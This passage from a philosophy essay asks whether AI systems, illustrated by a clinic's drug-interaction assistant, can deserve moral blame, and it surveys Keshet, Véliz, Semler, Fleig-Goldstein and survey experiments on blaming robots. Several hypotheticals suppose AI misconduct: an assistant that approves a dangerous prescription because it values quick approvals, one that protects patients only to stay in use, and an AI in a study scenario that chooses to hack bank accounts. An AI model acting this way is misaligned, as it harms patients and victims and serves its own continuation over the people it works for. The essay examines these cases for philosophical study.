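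Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 work on verbalizable representations concerns internal states whose content a model can put into words. If such a state also guides what the model does, the assistant could both report the information about the blood thinner and use it to choose its verdict. That would count toward access consciousness, and a functionalist would take it as evidence of something like a thought. Someone who holds that thinking requires experience would say that nothing had yet been shown about experience. Searle would ask whether the words mean anything to the model. All of them could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the assistant was thinking, because they disagree about what "thinking" refers to.

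Evidence from inside an AI system is useful, even though it can't settle what counts as thoughtful. Suppose a pharmacist says she would call an AI assistant's warning thoughtful only if the danger to the patient had caused it. Researchers may be able to find out whether it did, but they can't decide for her that thoughtfulness requires this.

### What a score leaves open

The same score can come from different processes. One assistant might get 190 prescriptions right by looking up dangerous pairs in a long table, and another by working out what each drug does to the blood. A better test will often tell them apart, because the assistant with the table will fail on a drug too new to be listed. If the two agreed on every prescription anyone could write, they would raise the same problem as Block's machine, and no further test of their answers could distinguish them.

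People who defend the models often reply that humans fail the same tests. Chan says he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake, and that he would write a program instead. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, concedes in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that many people fail with eight disks. He answers that we invented computers to be reliable where people aren't. This is a fair complaint about a product, but it doesn't address whether a system can reason at all. People who can reason also fail the puzzle, so failing it doesn't prove that a system can't.

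Human mistakes can also closely resemble a model's. In the Wason selection task, people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most get it wrong, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be an adult, even though the logic is the same. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models, which also reasoned better when the logical answer was believable.

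But pointing to human errors only counters the claim that failing a test proves a model cannot reason, and is not evidence that models do reason. People and models may also fail for different reasons. Someone who makes a mistake at move 600 has usually lost concentration, and can often see the mistake when a friend points it out. A model may have made the same mistake because it had stopped working out the moves. Researchers have to look at what happens before and after the failures to find out whether they are alike.

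Another question is how to score partly correct answers. Shojaee and colleagues gave no marks for a solution with one illegal move, so a list with 1,022 correct moves out of 1,023 scored the same as no answer. If they had counted correct moves instead, scores would have fallen much more gradually as the puzzles got harder. Their strict scoring suits a test of whether a model can finish the job unaided, while counting correct moves is better for testing whether it knows the method.

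The manager and the pharmacist set the pass mark at 190 out of 200, presumably by considering how many missed interactions a clinic can tolerate, which is a sensible way to decide whether to use the assistant. They might have accepted 180 if a second check were cheaper, or wanted 199 if the patients were sicker. Neither change would affect what goes on in the assistant when it reads a prescription, so it would be strange if either affected whether the assistant could deserve blame for what happened on Tuesday.

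## Arguments that only a thinking agent can be blamed

A good excuse shows that something blame requires was missing. Suppose a nurse has a seizure and knocks a tray of medicine onto a patient. Nobody should blame her, because she can't control her arm. Now suppose she gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle. She controls what she does but doesn't know what she is giving. Finally, suppose a two-year-old empties a bottle of pills into the sink. He controls his hands, and perhaps he knows where the pills will go, but he can't yet grasp why it matters that somebody needs them. The three cases suggest that blame requires control, knowledge and a grasp of moral reasons.

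Philosophers often separate excuses, which clear someone of blame for one act, from exemptions, which apply to everything an agent does. The seizure and the false label excuse the nurse, but her son is exempt. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts on purpose, but it has no moral obligations, so it doesn't deserve blame. If the software had cut the blood thinner out of Tuesday's record, someone might defend the assistant by saying it didn't know. But that is an excuse, and only something that could have been to blame needs one.

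According to Formosa and colleagues, the standard view of moral agency has two conditions, which they take from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. A moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally, and it must know enough about moral concepts and principles to tell what morality requires of it. On this view, both abilities depend on consciousness.

The excuses don't support that last claim. The two-year-old, the bear and the nurse with the mislabelled bottle are all conscious, so they must lack something else. A seizure often takes away consciousness, but a nurse whose arm jerked while she was awake would have just as good an excuse. Still, like the case of the biased employer, these cases leave open whether something without consciousness could be to blame. In the short essay *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) argues that animals and children aren't moral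 agents because they don't grasp moral reasons, and that computers won't grasp them either unless they can feel pleasure and pain. But children feel pain, so the comparison with children gives no reason to think that feeling is what a computer lacks.

The premise that only a thinking agent can be blamed is therefore most plausible if "thinking" means having control, knowledge and a grasp of moral reasons, but many sceptics about AI defend a more demanding account of thinking.

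### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet argues that language models can't be morally responsible, however good their answers are. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take an action as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
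4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and can't take actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

An agent bears commitments, in Keshet's sense, if its actions express a stance that it can answer for, justify or take back. He contrasts someone who deliberately deceives with someone who causes harm during a seizure. Only the deceiver has committed himself to a course of action. But requiring only control would also distinguish the two cases. And a nurse who forgets to pass on a patient's allergy may deserve blame for negligence, even though she hasn't committed herself to anything by forgetting. Keshet could answer that she is the sort of agent who makes commitments, and that she can take responsibility for the lapse when she finds out. Premise 1 is plausible as a claim about what kind of agent can be responsible,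 but not as a claim about every blameworthy act.

Keshet supports premise 2 with the example of a promise. Someone who means to keep a promise understands what she has committed to do and can later recognise whether she kept it. He thinks this requires thoughts that mean something to her, not only to observers. *When Doctors and AI Interact* similarly requires a responsible decision-maker in medicine to be aware of a decision as its own. The paper ties that awareness to consciousness, whereas Keshet relies mainly on intentionality.

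How much premise 2 requires depends on where meaning comes from. If Dennett was right that human thoughts get their meaning from the functions they evolved to serve through natural selection, then either people aren't responsible or responsibility requires only a kind of meaning that machines could have too. Keshet says he takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality ultimately is, and he allows that something physical might have it, so he needs evidence that language models in particular don't.

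The argument doesn't need premise 3. If responsibility requires two capacities and language models lack both, the conclusion follows without any mention of free will. Keshet includes premise 3 partly to block the idea that randomness makes a model free, and he is right that it doesn't. A doctor who flipped a coin to decide each prescription wouldn't be deciding more freely than her colleagues. The argument's distinction between language models and people therefore has to depend on premise 4.

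### From sampling to deliberation

Keshet supports premise 4 mostly by describing how the models work. Because sampling usually involves chance, the same prompt can get different answers. Keshet says this variation comes from random selection, not from a system that weighs alternatives and commits to one.

Sampling isn't choosing, but if a model makes choices, it probably makes them before sampling. One of the methods Keshet lists always takes the most probable token, which leaves nothing to chance, and a model using it can still flag one prescription and approve another. If the assistant gave the word "flag" a probability of 99% on Monday, any deliberation must have happened in the calculation of that probability.

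Suppose someone asks a doctor to bet, one word at a time, on what a careful pharmacist wrote about a prescription. To bet well on whether the next word is "safe" or "dangerous", she has to think about the drugs. Her answers are just probabilities for the next word, but she deliberates to produce them. The example shows that something can predict the next word and deliberate at the same time. It doesn't show that a language model deliberates, because the model may get its probabilities in some other way.

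Keshet argues that because the system samples the next token, it does not deliberate, but this follows only if nothing that samples tokens can deliberate. Without that premise, he commits the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn about. A physiologist could describe the doctor's brain as cells that fire when they receive strong enough signals, and the doctor might still have deliberated.

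Sometimes a low-level description does rule out deliberation. Block's machine takes its replies from a ready-made list, so it isn't weighing anything. But that description covers how the machine arrives at each reply, while "it samples the next token" covers only the final step. Block's machine could print its replies one token at a time too. What happens before the final step varies between models and can't be inferred from the fact that they predict tokens. Wu and colleagues found that their small model had developed a general method for following a chain of variables, whereas the Othello program, which also predicts tokens, shows no sign of comparing possible games before it moves.

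Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in training. But developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Imitating text is therefore not the only thing that shaped such a model, though this doesn't prove that the model deliberates.

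### Keshet's replies to his critics

One of the four objections Keshet considers is that if attributing beliefs and desires to a model predicts it well, the model is an agent, as a follower of Dennett might say. Keshet replies that such attributions are useful for prediction but don't show that the beliefs mean anything to the model. This wouldn't persuade Dennett, who would deny that there is any further fact to show. The reply is stronger when applied to blame, because the best way to predict a chess program is to attribute aims to it, and nobody thinks that makes the program answerable for anything.

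Functionalists object that a system with the right organisation would have the relevant mental states. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists can agree, as they do about Block's machine. Keshet also says that organisation isn't enough without intrinsic meaning and authorship. Functionalists think the right organisation would provide both, and Keshet gives no separate argument that it couldn't.

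Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as it came about in the right way. One well-known version requires reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Keshet accepts this requirement but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a model does. But a statistical mechanism might be how a system responds to reasons, so this argument has the same gap as the argument from sampling. The clinic could test part of Keshet's claim by giving the assistant Tuesday's prescription twice, with and without the other drug in the patient's record. If the verdict stayed the same, the assistant wasn't responding to the danger. If it changed, the assistant was responding to a reason, though perhaps without recognising it as one.

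Keshet's last reply is about models that argue well about ethics. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and justify breaking them in another. Keshet says the model can't reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. This is better evidence than the sampling step because it concerns commitment directly. But researchers could show a model both statements and check whether it reconciles them and then sticks to the result. If Keshet would dismiss even a consistent record as simulation, inconsistency isn't his real reason, and his case depends on the claim that a model's words mean nothing to it.

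### Véliz's moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise just as people do, but would never feel guilt or joy. Véliz thinks it could cause good and harm, as a hurricane can cause harm, but could not be a moral agent. Algorithms make some of the decisions people make and feel nothing, so she compares them to these zombies.

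Her argument can be set out like this:

1. A morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires valuing things and understanding what it means to harm someone.
3. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can value things and understand harm in this way.
4. Algorithms aren't sentient.
5. So algorithms aren't morally responsible.

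Premise 3 is the distinctive one. Véliz says that when people consider doing something that will hurt someone, they remember what pain is like, and they may even flinch. A machine without feelings could at most have a list of "values", each with a number for its importance. Following David Hume, she holds that belief alone doesn't move anyone to act morally. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the woman's reason. In her view, an agent must know what some pain and pleasure are like, but it needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour.

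Two of her supporting points are weaker, though Premise 3 doesn't depend on either. She says that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only programme it. But people now give language models reasons in ordinary words, and the models often change their answers. That may not be persuasion, but it isn't what she meant by programming. She also says that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input. If that rules out blaming algorithms, it may also rule out blaming people, who perhaps could not have acted otherwise given their brains and circumstances.

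Véliz expects a functionalist to object that a machine is a moral agent if it acts like one in every way. She answers that people may never build such a machine, because no set of rules can capture morality. If a programmer tells a robot not to make people cry, it will refuse to vaccinate children, and there will always be more exceptions to add. This is a serious problem for a robot that follows explicit rules, but less clearly a problem for a system that learns from examples.

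She thinks it more important that calling algorithms moral agents would help the people who design and run them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about blaming machines, but it isn't evidence that a machine doesn't deserve blame, just as the risk that a gang's leader will go free isn't evidence that his accomplice is innocent.

Véliz also denies that greater intelligence would make an algorithm a moral agent. Psychopaths can be very intelligent, but they lack guilt and sympathy, and she argues that they aren't full moral agents. Their case may show that moral agency requires moral emotions, which require sentience. But psychopaths are sentient, so their case doesn't support the idea that knowing what pain is like is enough to make someone appreciate moral reasons. Véliz says only that sentience is necessary.

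### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that responsibility doesn't require experience. She imagines philosophers and computer scientists who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except phenomenal consciousness. She accepts that the robot would need access consciousness, since it has to use its information in reasoning. She argues that it could still have four capacities that moral agency seems to require: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

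On the standard theory of action, people act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn, who relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she takes her passport to Zurich, though having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires are a harder case because wanting often does feel like something. But Thea can want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and want to write so that she can share what she knows, without any particular feeling. Some philosophers define desire by the pleasure of getting what one wants. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure and the desire are two different things. She adds that intentions are more like plans than feelings.

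The robot would also need moral concepts, which toddlers lack. Semler holds that having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately, and that moral agents must be able to do this in sophisticated ways. Pain is the obvious problem, because the robot couldn't know what it feels like. But the robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain changes their behaviour, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. Another philosopher, Rodogno, argues that grasping moral wrongness requires moral emotions, much as a blind person can't fully grasp red because she can't see how colours affect mood. Semler replies that denying her any concept of red is too strict, and that she can also learn that blue calms people and find out why.

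Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing what is morally relevant, counting it as a reason for or against an action, and changing a decision when the reasons change. In her example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that wouldn't. He might notice the bystander without counting the injury as a reason to take the slower route. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires feeling. People often learn that someone is in pain by being told. Véliz says that an agent must feel the pull of reasons, but people sometimes do what they judge to be right without feeling any pull, or against their feelings.

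In the clinic, counting something as a reason would be the hardest of these abilities to establish. A table of dangerous drug pairs also picks out a relevant fact and gives a different result when that fact changes, but it does not count harm to the patient as a reason.

Semler uses Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding and sees nothing on it that requires experience. Some critics think this account is too intellectual and that moral understanding also requires empathy. Psychopaths are often good at working out what other people feel but don't share the feeling, and some philosophers conclude that sharing it is necessary for moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they aren't, the reason may be something else, such as poor control over their conduct.

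### Understanding pain without feeling it

The people in Semler's examples have all felt something, even if not the pain they are thinking about. Véliz can therefore say that an agent needs some experience of its own to start understanding other people's. Semler doubts that people understand others in this way. Someone who has sometimes been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus.

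The octopus example isn't decisive, since people may care about an octopus's suffering only because they know from their own lives that suffering is bad. Whether the robot can fully understand why pain is bad depends on what makes it bad. If pain is bad because people want it to stop, the robot can grasp the whole explanation, since it can know what people want. If pain is bad because of how it feels, the robot can know that pain is bad but can't fully understand why. It would be a little like Eleanor, who takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why.

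Semler could reply that incomplete understanding may still be enough for blame. She describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She asks what else it would need to be responsible, and says that defenders of the consciousness requirement should answer. That demand is fair, but it does not prove her claim, which she admits is partly speculative because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness.

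Semler also considers whether the robot would have any motive to act morally. Most philosophers deny that people act only for their own pleasure, so she thinks good feelings can't be the only possible motive. The robot could want other people to be well off. Another objection is that she has weakened the idea of moral agency until a robot qualifies. Semler replies that acting for moral reasons was part of what she meant by moral agency from the start, and that her robot can do this. If responsibility depends on recognising and understanding those reasons, she argues, the robot can be responsible too. She concedes that people who think responsibility is essentially about emotions won't accept this.

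Semler's conclusion is about what is possible. She doesn't claim any present AI system has these capacities, and she says simple chatbots aren't moral agents. Formosa and colleagues also allow for a limited moral agent without consciousness, perhaps one that combines ethical principles with learning from examples. But they think current systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. So a sceptic could be right about the clinic's assistant even if Semler is right about the robot. The sceptic would have to show that the assistant lacks one of the four capacities, not just that it feels nothing.

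### What makes people blame a machine

What prompts people to blame something is different from what would justify the blame. Someone may swear at a printer, which deserves no blame, or feel no anger at a charming surgeon who deserves a lot of it. Stuart and Kneer (2021) say in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that even if people blame machines, this doesn't settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. But philosophers often appeal to common reactions. Véliz, for instance, says that people don't feel moral outrage against algorithms, a claim researchers can test.

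Stuart and Kneer told people about Jarvis, who manages a potato farm and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Among the 513 people they analysed, Jarvis's knowledge made a large difference to how wrong the act seemed, but whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no significant difference overall. People could also answer that the robot only "knew", in quotation marks. *Till I can get my satisfaction (2025)*, a paper on the public desire to punish AI, cites their finding that people didn't treat the robot's knowledge as purely metaphorical. The paper suggests that people who see agency in an AI system may also see it as a suitable target for punishment.

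In a second experiment in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart varied the robot's abilities. They recruited 374 Americans online and analysed the answers of 347. Each person read one of six versions of the story, which combined three kinds of robot with two outcomes. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". The middle one had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced one also had something like emotions, such as "distress" that it had learned to associate with a low battery. Every Jarvis was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. Many people fell ill in half the versions, and nobody did in the rest.

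People rated on seven-point scales how much blame Jarvis deserved and whether it knew it was putting people's health at risk, which was Kneer and Stuart's measure of recklessness. The simplest robot got much lower ratings on both than the other two. Leaving aside variation due to the outcome, the differences between robots accounted for about 35% of the variation in recklessness ratings and 13% of the variation in blame ratings. Neither the emotions nor whether anyone fell ill made a significant difference. All three robots' actions seemed about equally wrong.

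This pattern resembles the excuse of ignorance. A robot without a concept of health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health, so people blame it less. Kneer and Stuart attribute the change to the robot's ability to think about other minds, but the middle robot gained several abilities at once, and any of them might have caused the change. The emotions are also a poor test of whether people think blame requires sentience, since "distress" about a low battery may not have sounded much like feeling.

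Kneer and Stuart also conclude that people shift blame from the company to a more sophisticated robot. People did think it less wrong for the company to use such a robot, but the difference in blame was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055, when researchers normally require less than 0.05). The evidence that blame shifts is therefore only suggestive.

A newer set of experiments varied how much the AI system decided for itself. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user and an AI system together bring about the hacking of bank accounts. In their first study, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack. Fifty people gave the AI an average of 78.4 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. About 160 others then read one of three versions:

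| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and tells the AI to hack | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chooses the goal, AI decides to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses the goal and decides to hack | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. Even when it was only following instructions, it received nearly half the maximum blame. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, people judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI. People seem to care who made the decision, but they don't treat a machine's decision quite like a person's.

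Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving AI. The jurors divided legal fault, which isn't the same as moral blame, among the victim, the user, the company running the system and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both of their stories, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. How much fault they gave it was at most weakly related to how much planning and self-control (a correlation of 0.12) or pain and pleasure (0.11) they saw in the AI systems they used themselves. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero. The jurors might have seen the AI systems in the stories differently from the ones they used, though.

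Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the company. Some of this happened because jurors increased everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% of cases the victim or user got more than that would have given them. Véliz worries that blaming machines lets the people behind them escape blame, but when these jurors could no longer blame the machine, they didn't always shift the blame back to the company.

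## Accounts of blame that do not require a thinking agent

Jurors and survey participants often give a machine some of the blame, and several philosophers have tried to make sense of this without first deciding whether the machine thinks. Some change what it takes to be a moral agent. Others ask what blame is for, when resentment is fitting, or what a system must do to prove that it holds to a norm. Not all of them reject the linking premise.

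### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend what they call "mind-less morality", in which an agent can do good or evil without free will or mental states. They define an agent as anything that is interactive (its state changes in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without a stimulus), and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

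Whether something has these features depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of facts an observer chooses to consider. Suppose the clinic's assistant stores notes on the doctors' corrections and rechecks old prescriptions overnight. A nurse who sees only prescriptions and verdicts would find all three features. An engineer who also sees the software that stores the notes might say that the rules never change, because that software does the same thing every day. At the engineer's level, the assistant isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent.

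Floridi and Sanders then define morality by a threshold on something the observer can measure. The clinic might set the threshold at a 1% risk of serious bleeding. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it, so Tuesday's approval would make the assistant evil by this definition.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or bad action if it was the source of the action. Responsibility requires more, such as the right intentions. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of something good, and people reward it, though the search may be only a game to the dog. The clinic could likewise hold the assistant accountable for what happened on Tuesday by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it, without deciding whether it deserved this.

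One worry is that people could choose whichever level of abstraction suits them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It asks whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. A developer facing a lawsuit would have a motive to pick a level at which the answer is yes. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the purpose of an inquiry limits which level people can choose, and that anyone who wants to know why a patient nearly died has to look at the software too.

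The threshold is a bigger problem, because a nurse who makes one honest mistake in thirty years has violated it, and nobody would call her evil. "Evil" here classifies what an agent did rather than what it deserves. "Moral agent" has also lost its usual meaning, which includes being responsible for what one does. Brey (2014) prefers to call artefacts "moral factors". A sceptic can accept everything Floridi and Sanders say about the assistant and still hold that only a thinking agent deserves blame.

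### What blaming a machine could achieve

Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, a question they distinguish from whether AI systems can be blameworthy. They consider six things that blame does among people and check which it could still do if the target were an AI system.

| Function of blame | What it does | Must the target be able to respond? |
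|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Makes the guilty suffer as they deserve | Yes, blame must be able to harm it |
| Changing behaviour | Gets the target to act better | Yes, it must learn from blame or trigger a repair |
| Conversation | Starts a discussion of what was wrong | Only if it is to take part |
| Protest | Puts on record that the conduct was unacceptable | No |
| Signalling | Shows others which norms the blamer holds | No |
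| Managing relationships | Adjusts trust after a breach | No, but it must be able to meet or breach standards |

Altehenger and Menges set aside retribution as a purpose of blaming AI systems. They deny that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they doubt that blame could harm present AI systems, which plausibly have no painful experiences. They find changing behaviour a more promising purpose, because a supervisor could reprogram a system after complaints, or a system could learn from blame directly. They add that a well-designed system wouldn't respond to blame by blaming someone else, as people often do.

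It isn't obvious which system should learn from the blame, though. In the blog post *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, timfduffy argues for treating language models as responsible partly because this should make them act better. But he leans towards holding only the particular instance responsible, since instances share little or no memory. The instance that approved Tuesday's prescription may never run again, in which case blaming it could improve only its successors.

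Protest and signalling don't have this problem. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians can protest against these priorities even if the car will never understand them, just as people protest against what slaveholders did long ago. The comparison is imperfect because the slaveholders could have understood the protest at the time. Altehenger and Menges can say that protesting against a flood would be strange because a flood, unlike the car, has no priorities to object to.

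That answer relies on an assumption about the car's states. Altehenger and Menges discuss only systems that have states representing how things are, states that set goals, and the ability to act on both. They say such a system has a mind in a minimal sense, though not experiences or emotions. A functionalist might well say it thinks. Their argument therefore still requires some kind of thinking, though not a rich kind.

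Blame can be useful even when it is undeserved. If, to show how seriously it takes safety, a hospital blamed a nurse who did nothing wrong, her colleagues might become more careful and patients might feel reassured. Altehenger and Menges accept this distinction between useful and deserved blame. They claim only that the benefits of blaming AI systems give us some reason to do it, which other reasons may outweigh, and they say that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy.

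They add that the usual moral objection to blaming the innocent is that blame hurts them, and it probably doesn't hurt an AI system. This is a good reason to think the clinic wouldn't wrong its assistant by blaming it. But the nurse could still object that the accusation is false. If blaming the assistant implies that it disregarded the patient, and it was incapable of regarding or disregarding anyone, the blame is mistaken even though it hurts nobody.

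### When resentment would be fitting

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that resentment, indignation and gratitude respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do. In his example, someone stepping on your hand may hurt as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will resent it only if he does it out of contempt. On accounts that follow Strawson's, being morally responsible means being an appropriate target of these "reactive attitudes".

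This approach starts from how people treat one another rather than from a theory of mind, but it may still have to address whether AI systems think. People can resent things that don't deserve it, so Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, set two conditions for a responsible AI system. People must be disposed to react to it with attitudes such as resentment, and it must really have the capacities that members of the moral community ordinarily have. The experiments in which people blamed robots are evidence only about the first condition.

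The capacities include having reactive attitudes oneself, seeing other people's as demands for better treatment, and responding to those demands. Smith and Vickers think this requires emotions, because resentment is partly emotional. They conclude that only "strong AI", which has an inner life, could be responsible, and that resenting "weak AI" is always a mistake because it imitates people without having a will. Although this account starts from everyday practice, it requires more than many definitions of thinking do.

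Their two categories leave out a possible system that has aims, weighs people's demands and changes its conduct in response, yet feels nothing, like the robot Semler imagines. Companies raise a similar difficulty. Smith and Vickers discuss Deborah Tollefsen's argument that people can rightly resent a company, such as a tobacco company that lied about cigarettes, because it deliberates as a group and can respond to moral criticism. But a company doesn't seem to have feelings of its own. Smith and Vickers could say that its members feel remorse on its behalf, but then the feelings of the people who run an AI system might count as the system's in the same way.

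Smith and Vickers also consider whether weak AI systems could become so common that their abilities would count as ordinary. They answer that people wouldn't start blaming three-year-olds for murder if most of the population were three. That is surely right, but it counts against defining the standard by what is ordinary. If numbers alone can't change who is responsible, these capacities must matter for some further reason, and Smith and Vickers say less about that reason.

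Under Strawson's approach, the clinic can at least look for signs of indifference to the patient. Suppose the assistant registered the blood thinner on Tuesday but approved the prescription anyway because the clinic had trained it to value quick approvals. This would look more like indifference than if it had never registered the drug, and the patient's family would have a better case for resentment. Smith and Vickers would still ask whether the assistant could take the family's anger as a demand for better treatment or could only produce an apology.

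### Testing for commitment

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) says, like Keshet, that responsibility requires commitments. But he thinks researchers can test for them without first finding out what a system believes or whether it is conscious.

Fleig-Goldstein's test starts from a resource-rational strategy, which is the best strategy for a given goal and environment that is available to a system with certain constraints, such as limited memory or time. A system has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity if it still uses the best available strategy after its constraints change. For example, a chess program that looks five moves ahead may rely on a rule of thumb that works very well at that depth. If its owners then let it look fifty moves ahead, it has the capacity only if it replaces the rule with whatever works best at the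 new depth. Fleig-Goldstein claims that having this capacity with respect to a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to that goal.

Commitments vary in strength. One vegan eats meat whenever a restaurant offers nothing else, while another gives in only when starving on a desert island. To compare them, Fleig-Goldstein looks at the set of constraints under which each one fails. If *B*₁ is the first vegan's set and *B*₂ the second's, then the second has the stronger commitment if

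*B*₂ ⊊ *B*₁

which means that everything that defeats the second vegan also defeats the first, but not the other way round. Some people can't be ranked by this method, such as someone who eats meat only when no other food is available and someone who eats it only to avoid social awkwardness.

Fleig-Goldstein sees signs of a limited commitment to rational norms in language models. The older model GPT-3 would often agree when a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, but GPT-4 kept to the right answer. This is weak evidence, because training against this particular trick could have had the same effect. He also describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologized, and drew another. Failing to correct a mistake that someone keeps pointing out is stronger evidence against commitment than making it once.

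Whether a failure deserves blame depends on the constraint that caused it. Fleig-Goldstein's example is a driver who misses a change in the speed limit:

- If another car was overtaking dangerously and took all her attention, the failure is excusable. It was wrong, but she isn't blameworthy.
- If she was upset about work, it is forgivable, which in his sense means that she deserves blame and a ticket but remains a competent driver.
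- If she was drunk, and does the same thing twice more, she loses her licence because she isn't competent to drive.

He suggests that constraints are excusable if the agent can't reasonably improve them and forgivable if it can. Incompetence means being unable to improve enough. If the clinic's software had cut the blood thinner from Tuesday's record, the assistant's failure might therefore be excusable. If the assistant kept approving the same combination after repeated corrections, it would be incompetent and not blameworthy.

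This test may in effect measure thinking, because changing strategy to suit new conditions is close to the flexible problem-solving that many functionalists would count as thinking. Fleig-Goldstein leaves open whether responsibility requires inner mental states, but says that if it does, passing his test is enough to show that they are present. He also suggests that if having a belief is a kind of commitment, his test could detect beliefs. He has therefore replaced a vague requirement with a testable one, but hasn't shown that a system with no thoughts could be to blame.

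The test does improve on Turing's imitation game in one respect, because it would expose Block's machine. If someone deleted half the list inside the machine, it would get stuck and not find another way to hold a conversation. A tester who could only type messages would never find this out.

But some very simple things also pass the test for having commitments. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting if it fetched bread when empty and ordered more when the bread box was also empty. He replies that a weak commitment to toasting doesn't make something a responsible agent, because blame requires strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, which for moral blame are moral norms.

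Even then, a system could pursue a moral aim for the wrong reason. Fleig-Goldstein says that someone who recycles only to seem virtuous, so as to mislead people later, still has a limited commitment to recycling. By the same reasoning, an assistant that protected patients only because this kept it in use would have a similar commitment to protecting them. Researchers could test whether it still protected patients when doing so no longer kept it in use. If it did, they would know that the commitment was robust. They would not know whether the assistant understood why harming patients is wrong, which matters to anyone who thinks blame requires moral understanding.

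His account also implies, oddly, that a person so callous that no criticism could ever change him would count as incompetent rather than blameworthy. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this and says that confining such a person could still be justified, though not because the person deserves it.

### The responsibility gap

Some writers want to blame machines because they fear there may be nobody else to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that people can't fairly be held responsible for a machine they can't predict or control. Manufacturers or operators could usually foresee what a traditional machine would do, but he argued that they can't do this for a machine that learns, even in principle. If the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is. Matthias thought society would have to either accept this gap or stop using such machines, and he considered stopping unrealistic.

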